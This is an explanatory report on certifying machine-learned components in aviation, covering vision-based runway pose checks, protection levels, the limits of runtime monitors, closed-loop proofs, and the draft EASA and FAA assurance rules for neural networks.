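Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking. If the predictions are sound, the sum exceeds a value s with probability e^(−s/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore rejects one good image in 1,000, which causes a false alarm about every half minute at 30 images per second. If every σ is too small by the factor of 1.2, the sum is 1.44 times too large and the same threshold rejects about 8 good images in 1,000.

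To test detection, the team moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, but an error that large is easy to detect, and the team reported no detection rate. The paper's pseudocode also reverses the final comparison, so a programmer who copied it would accept the inconsistent images and reject the good ones.

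The check cannot detect errors that move all four corners to where they would appear from a different aircraft position, because the corners still fit together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection gets worse as the errors become more correlated. The check would also pass if the network picked the wrong one of two identical parallel runways.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a follow-up by Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), describes how to bound the position error when the check finds nothing. The error should exceed this bound, called a *protection level*, only with a stated small probability, even if there is an undetected fault. If the protection level is larger than the operation can tolerate, the aircraft must rely on other instruments.

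In a simulated approach to a runway 50 metres wide, estimating the aircraft's position from the runway's four corners gave poor protection levels (limits on the position error). At 2 km, the limit along the track was more than 700 metres. The sideways and vertical limits were between 24 and 52 metres, too large to confirm that the aircraft was lined up with the runway. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the limits at 2 km fell to less than 140 metres along the track, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. At 1 km, using 30 points instead of four reduced the limit along the track from over 400 metres to under 26.

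These limits assume that each corner fails independently, once in 10,000 images. Bruvik and colleagues note that nobody has measured the real rate, whereas GPS has years of fault records. With four corners, the method covers only one faulty corner at a time. If faults are independent, two or more corners fail together in about six of every 100 million images, which is negligible compared with the total allowed risk of one in 100,000. But if a shadow or a patch of fog caused a second fault in a tenth of the images with one faulty corner, multiple faults would occur in about 4 of every 100,000 images, four times the allowed risk.

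### What each monitor can miss

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detector | Whether the image resembles the training images | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Predicted uncertainty | How large an error the network predicts | Errors in conditions absent from the training images |
| Temporal consistency | Whether successive estimates fit the way an aircraft can move | Steady or slowly growing errors |
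| Independent sensor | Whether another source gives the same position | Errors smaller than the sensor's own, and all errors while it is unavailable |

An out-of-distribution detector can also be too strict. Most dirt on the lens did no harm in NASA's tests, so a detector that reacted to every speck would stop the aircraft needlessly. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a related check, based on rules extracted from TaxiNet. It accepted 82 percent of the test images. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system stops or switches to a safe mode.

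Temporal consistency is good at catching an estimate that jumps by 5 metres between two images, but a false drift of 0.1 metres per second is much harder to catch. At a taxi speed of 5 metres per second, this drift looks like an aircraft pointing about 1 degree off the centreline, which is far less than TaxiNet's average heading error. After a minute, the estimate would be wrong by 6 metres.

An independent sensor is the strongest of the four, but it may be unavailable when the aircraft needs it most. Landing by camera is attractive partly because it still works when someone jams the satellite signals. An aircraft that uses GPS to check the camera would lose that check during jamming and have to fall back on inertial sensors, a radio altimeter or ground transmitters.

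### When one cause defeats both

Suppose, for illustration, that the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 landings and the monitor misses 1 percent of these errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, an undetected error occurs once in 100,000 landings.

Now suppose a tenth of the errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and 1 percent of the rest:

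0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

An undetected error now occurs once in about 9,200 landings, nearly 11 times as often. Improving the monitor so that it missed only 0.1 percent of the other errors would lower the rate only to about one in 9,900. Adding a second monitor that works on a different principle would lower it to about one in 92,000, even if that monitor missed a tenth of the errors, provided its misses were independent of the first monitor's.

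Airbus's landing network provides evidence that the same conditions can cause a network's errors and make its warnings of them less reliable. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million real images from landings at several airports, by day and night. On ordinary test data, the uncertainties the network predicted in the image matched the actual errors well. But in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, the network failed in several images, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently show it.

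Klushyn and colleagues describe how a wrong position with a low predicted uncertainty could affect the rest of the aircraft. The filter that estimates the aircraft's state gives more weight to measurements with lower uncertainty, so it would give the wrong position too much weight. They recommend additional checks to detect unfamiliar conditions.

To show with 95 percent confidence that shared causes account for less than 1 percent of network errors, a developer would need about 300 such errors, none of them from a shared cause. At one error per 1,000 landings, collecting them would take about 300,000 landings. A simulator can produce errors much faster, but only from causes that its designers have included.

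### Why proving the controller safe is not enough

If p and θ are the true values, it is easy to prove that the steering rule brings the aircraft back to the centreline. If the network's estimate of p is always b metres too high, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft b metres off the centreline, at p = −b. A constant heading error of c degrees adds another 0.59c metres.

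If TaxiNet's average errors were constant and pushed the aircraft in the same direction, the aircraft would settle 5.9 metres from the centreline. With errors twice as large, it would settle 11.7 metres away, outside the 8-metre limit in Păsăreanu and colleagues' study. The controller would still have worked as proved, just as a landing planner can compute an optimal path from a wrong altitude.

Engineers can prove, for example, that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as the estimation errors are below a given size. But nobody can write this condition as a formula, so two studies replace it with something a computer can check.

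Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway images from p, θ and two more numbers that represent other variation. They connected it to the controller to form a system with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for the kind of closed-loop analysis that works for ACAS Xu. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves toward the centre for every image the generator can produce.

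The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The two further numbers were meant to capture changes along that stretch, such as whether a centreline dash is visible, so there is no reason to expect the proof to cover fog or an afternoon shadow. The team also measured how closely the generator reproduced its training images, but that does not measure how well it covers conditions missing from them.

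Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities from the test images. The network had assigned the heading to the correct class, out of three, 70 percent of the time. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The method works for a network of any size, but it assumes that images in service resemble the test images.

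The model also draws each error independently of the one before, but real errors from a shadow or a dirty lens persist from image to image. Independent errors to the left and right largely cancel out, while persistent ones keep pushing the aircraft the same way, so the real risk could be much higher than the calculated risk.

A simplex monitor also needs a limit on the estimation error, like the 5-metre altitude allowance in the earlier rocket example. For a camera-based landing, the protection level could serve as this limit. With only four runway corners and no other source of orientation, the monitor would have to allow for a vertical error of at least 24 metres at a distance of 2 km, where an aircraft on a normal 3-degree approach is only about 105 metres up.

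## European rules being written for learned components

A developer who cannot trace requirements to a network's parameters needs other evidence. EASA, the European authority, proposes to accept evidence about the data, the training and the finished network, an approach it calls *learning assurance*. Its rules are still drafts, and the agency plans to exclude learned components at first from assurance levels A and B, where a failure could cause a crash or serious injuries.

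### From tracing code to tracing data

Under EASA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, a developer must show with adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerate disturbed inputs.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side to the complete system. EASA adds another V for collecting data, training the network and testing it, which makes a W. Engineers then build the network into the aircraft's software and hardware, and DO-178C applies as usual.

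An inspector who cannot trace a network's output to a requirement can still check whether it occurred under conditions that the developer declared and tested. EASA calls the description of these conditions a "proxy" for traceability in its latest draft, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. This proxy is much weaker than traceability because it establishes the conditions under which the network should work, but not why any particular output is right.

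### A taxiing network, step by step

EASA's 2024 concept paper, a non-binding guide for applicants, includes Boeing's automatic taxiing system as a use case. The example below applies EASA's objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize them, step by step to a network of that kind, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The figures are illustrative. In this example, the hazard analysis rates leaving the taxiway as a major failure, which makes the function level C.

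The engineers begin with the operational design domain. "Daylight" would be too vague a description, because the network in NASA's tests did well only at certain times of day. A finer description might distinguish five times of day, four kinds of weather, three pavement conditions, ten airports, and a clean or dirty lens. Simulating all 1,200 combinations for three minutes each would take 60 hours. Collecting real images of them would take far longer and would not reveal a condition missing from the list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a systematic method for writing these descriptions. For a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, the method produced a more detailed description than earlier attempts had, though a detailed description can still be incomplete.

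The developer must next show that the image data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and must keep separate sets for training and testing. Labelling errors are easy to miss. If the equipment that measures the true offset is always half a metre out, the network learns the same error, but it still scores very well in testing because the test labels contain the error too.

During training, the developer records how each version of the network was produced from the raw data, so that an investigator can later trace a fault. The training tools need formal qualification only if the developer argues that they reliably produce a safe network. EASA prefers evidence about the finished network, whose parameters no longer change. Similarly, developers following DO-178C test the compiled code because they seldom qualify the compiler. But a compiler is meant to preserve what the programmer wrote,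 whereas in machine learning "the whole training process influences the output", according to a joint EASA report quoted by Aviation Today (2021). The hardware used for training can also affect the output.

The developer must then put a number on how well the network generalizes. Call an estimate bad if it is more than 3 metres out. If a fraction q of n independent test images gives bad estimates, a standard result bounds the true fraction p with 95 percent confidence:

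p ≤ q + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 15,000 images, the margin is one percentage point, provided the images played no part in training. A bound based on the training images must account for the network having been fitted to them. The simplest way is to add the logarithm of the number of possible networks to ln 20. A network with 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each can take 2^800,000 forms, so the same margin would require about 2.8 billion images. Developers therefore have good reason to rely on separate test data.

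Independence is the difficult condition to meet, because successive images from one taxi run are nearly identical. As a result, 15,000 images from 50 runs may carry little more information than 50 images would, and the margin for 50 images is 17 percentage points. The images must also come from the conditions the aircraft will meet in service. The formula assumes this but provides no way to check it.

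For robustness, the developer can use a verifier, though its proofs cover camera noise and not shadows.

Finally, the engineers convert the network for the flight computer, for example by rounding its parameters from 32 bits to 8, and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour. This is one of the easier steps because they can run both versions on the same images and compare the outputs without knowing the true offset. If they later change the processor, they must work out which evidence still holds.

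### Objectives with and without a method

EASA managed a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for meeting the hardest objectives. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report, the project investigated whether data are representative and whether a network generalizes and is robust. It identified some methods and tools, but the European rules do not yet contain a settled list of acceptable ones. The assessment below is an inference from the cases described so far and concerns what is technically possible.

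| Objective | Small controller with a few measured inputs | Camera-based network |
|---|---|---|
| State the operating conditions | Possible, as ranges of speed, height and so on | Only in part, since nobody can list every visual condition |
| Show that the data are representative | Possible, with a grid or a good simulator | No accepted measure |
| Measure performance on separate data | Possible | Possible for the conditions in the data |
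| Bound the errors on unseen inputs | Verifiers can prove some properties for all inputs in a range | Statistical bounds only |
| Show robustness | Verifiers can often prove it | Provable for small changes to given images |
| Show that the flight version matches the trained one | Possible | Possible |
| Explain the outputs | No way to trace them to individual parameters | The same, though heatmaps can show which parts of an image mattered |

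A controller like the ACAS Xu networks could therefore meet most of these objectives, but none of them requires a proof of closed-loop safety. The ACAS Xu networks passed many single-output checks and still caused collisions in simulation, so a controller's developer would have to write closed-loop safety into the requirements.

When a developer cannot fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

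### What the drafts cover

European rules use two scales that are easy to confuse. Assurance levels A to E describe how bad a failure could be, while AI levels 0 to 3 describe how much authority the system has. EASA (2026) set out the AI levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. A learned autopilot overseen by an attentive pilot would be at AI level 2 but could still be at assurance level A.

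| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, draft rules | AI levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, non-binding guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI level 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983, industry standard | Supervised learning with frozen parameters, up to assurance level C | Draft, due by the end of 2026 |

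The proposed rules respond to the European Union's AI Act. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA says that until binding rules exist, it applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

Proposed Issue 03 matters most for learned controllers because many of them are trained with reinforcement learning. EASA's announcement lists reinforcement learning as an addition but does not give the objectives a developer would have to meet. The blog post also describes an independent "operational oversight system" in the draft, which could replace human monitoring at AI level 3. This sounds like a runtime monitor, but the description does not specify whether the system must have a verified backup or how early it must intervene.

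The other idea is to give credit for safety benefits. If a learned function demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A function that would normally need level B might then need only level C, the highest that ED-324 covers. This could become an important route to approval if it survives the consultation, but it would also create an incentive to overstate benefits, which may be why a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

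The joint standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. That date is probably a placeholder, since the page also gives 31 December 2020 for the committee's statement of concerns, which came out in April 2021.

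The standard leaves reinforcement learning to a second edition, and EUROCAE's study of what that would require is due in June 2027. A company with a controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore has draft guidance from the regulator but no agreed standard for complying with it.

### The FAA starts from applications

The FAA agrees that machine learning needs new evidence. The *Technical Discipline* page for its chief adviser on the subject states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the FAA has not proposed general rules. It keeps the existing process for hazards and systems, and settles what is new about each project in an issue paper, which records how one applicant will comply. Its 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk functions and with networks that do not learn in service.

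Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because the standard concentrates on how developers build a network, while the FAA wants more evidence about the network that actually flies. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics:

- precision, meaning how closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
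- expected error
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

The FAA's objection resembles the old complaint that DO-178C assures a process and not a safe product. The objection is strongest for small networks, which a verifier can examine directly. For a camera-based network, test results mean little unless the inspector knows how the developer chose the images, so process evidence remains necessary.

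FAA-sponsored research has gone further than either authority's approvals. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings supply images, and neural networks estimate the offset and heading. The argument has to establish three "overarching properties":

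- *Intent*: the requirements describe what the aircraft needs.
- *Correctness*: the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

MCAS on the 737 MAX would have failed on intent, so the scheme addresses a weakness of the older process. Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can identify the parameters that serve no requirement. Paul and colleagues chose level A to test their arguments on a demanding case. Their report is not FAA policy. Another US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses runtime assurance among other methods and still recommends new AI-specific standards.

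There seems to be no public record of any authority approving a learned function in a flight-critical role on a civil aircraft. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes is level D, and the runway-overrun alert that Brazil approved cannot move the controls. The X-62A's learned agents flew in military experiments with a pilot ready to take over.

A company selling worldwide may have to satisfy both the FAA and EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make learned functions uneconomic. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The agreement does not yet give applicants a common method.

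### Reinforcement learning as a test case

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) try to extend AMLAS, an existing assurance method for supervised learning, to learning without a fixed data set. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of a written safety argument. If the network fails verification, the developer goes back to an earlier stage.

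In one example, a network steers a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach a goal before its energy runs out while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. Since the network has complete control of the vehicle, its safety requirements are the same as the vehicle's. No single command is right or wrong, so engineers have to judge whole journeys. The FAA's first characteristic, agreement with expected outputs, therefore has no obvious meaning for this network.

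The example also shows how easily a requirement can be misworded. The hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones over the journey could endanger the cargo. The resulting requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps", which doesn't say that separate visits count toward the same total. Read literally, it allows a vehicle to stay for 15 steps, leave, and return for another 15. The collision requirement is worse, since its wording could mean that the vehicle needs only a 10 percent chance of avoiding the obstacle, when the intended limit is presumably a 10 percent chance of hitting it. Imrie and colleagues judge these requirements clear enough to pass on unchanged to the engineers who design the reward. A reward based on the literal wording could teach the vehicle to move in and out of unsafe zones.

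In the data stage, AMLAS-RL replaces requirements on a data set with requirements on the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the same kind of inputs as the real sensors. Training must visit the important states often enough. An independent team writes the plan for verifying the result.

This is a sensible translation of EASA's data objectives, but the developer still has to show that the simulator is accurate enough. InnoCube's simulator, for example, left out some of the real reaction wheels' behaviour. AMLAS-RL specifies where evidence about the simulator belongs in the argument, but it does not provide a way to find effects that the simulator's designers never thought of.

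The example's targets are also far looser than aviation's. Its collision limit is 10 percent, so 29 independent missions without a collision would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets it.

### Can data support a critical function?

The obvious objection to learning assurance is that no realistic data set can show that failures are as rare as aviation requires. For the taxiing network, the limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 hours, and showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure. At 20 minutes of taxiing per flight, 500 aircraft making five flights a day would need about a year. The network could run in the background while pilots steer, similar to the "shadow operations" that the blog post describes in EASA's draft. At the same rate of flying, it would take about 100 years to show that hazardous failures are rare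 enough, and about 10,000 years for catastrophic ones.

One reply is that authorities do not require developers to measure such rates for conventional software either. The committee writing ED-324 argues this way in a presentation, which states that a deployed network is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at accepted error thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the first position. If the requirement allows one bad estimate in 1,000 images, a network that meets it counts as correct, but the hazard analysis still has to use the error rate. Someone then has to show that the rate holds in service and that the errors do not come in long runs, so the statistical problem remains.

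The regulators' better reply is that they do not yet rely on data to assure the most critical functions. EASA's initial policy excludes levels A and B, and the ED-324 committee says it set its limit at level C to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to the taxiing calculation, level C is also roughly where direct evidence stops being practical. This answers the objection for less critical functions, but regulators will still have to address it if they extend the rules to levels A and B.

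The blog post describes EASA's aim for critical functions as bounded and managed uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. In practice that means restricting where the network may operate and containing its errors there. ASTM's standard for runtime assurance already describes how a trusted monitor and backup can do this. EASA is considering monitors as a means of compliance, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that being part of a larger system does not in itself lower a network's assurance level, and the network must meet the level the safety assessment assigns it. The prospects of a learned flight controller may therefore depend on whether an authority will assign the network level C if it is paired with a level A monitor and backup, and no civil approval seems to have tested that yet.
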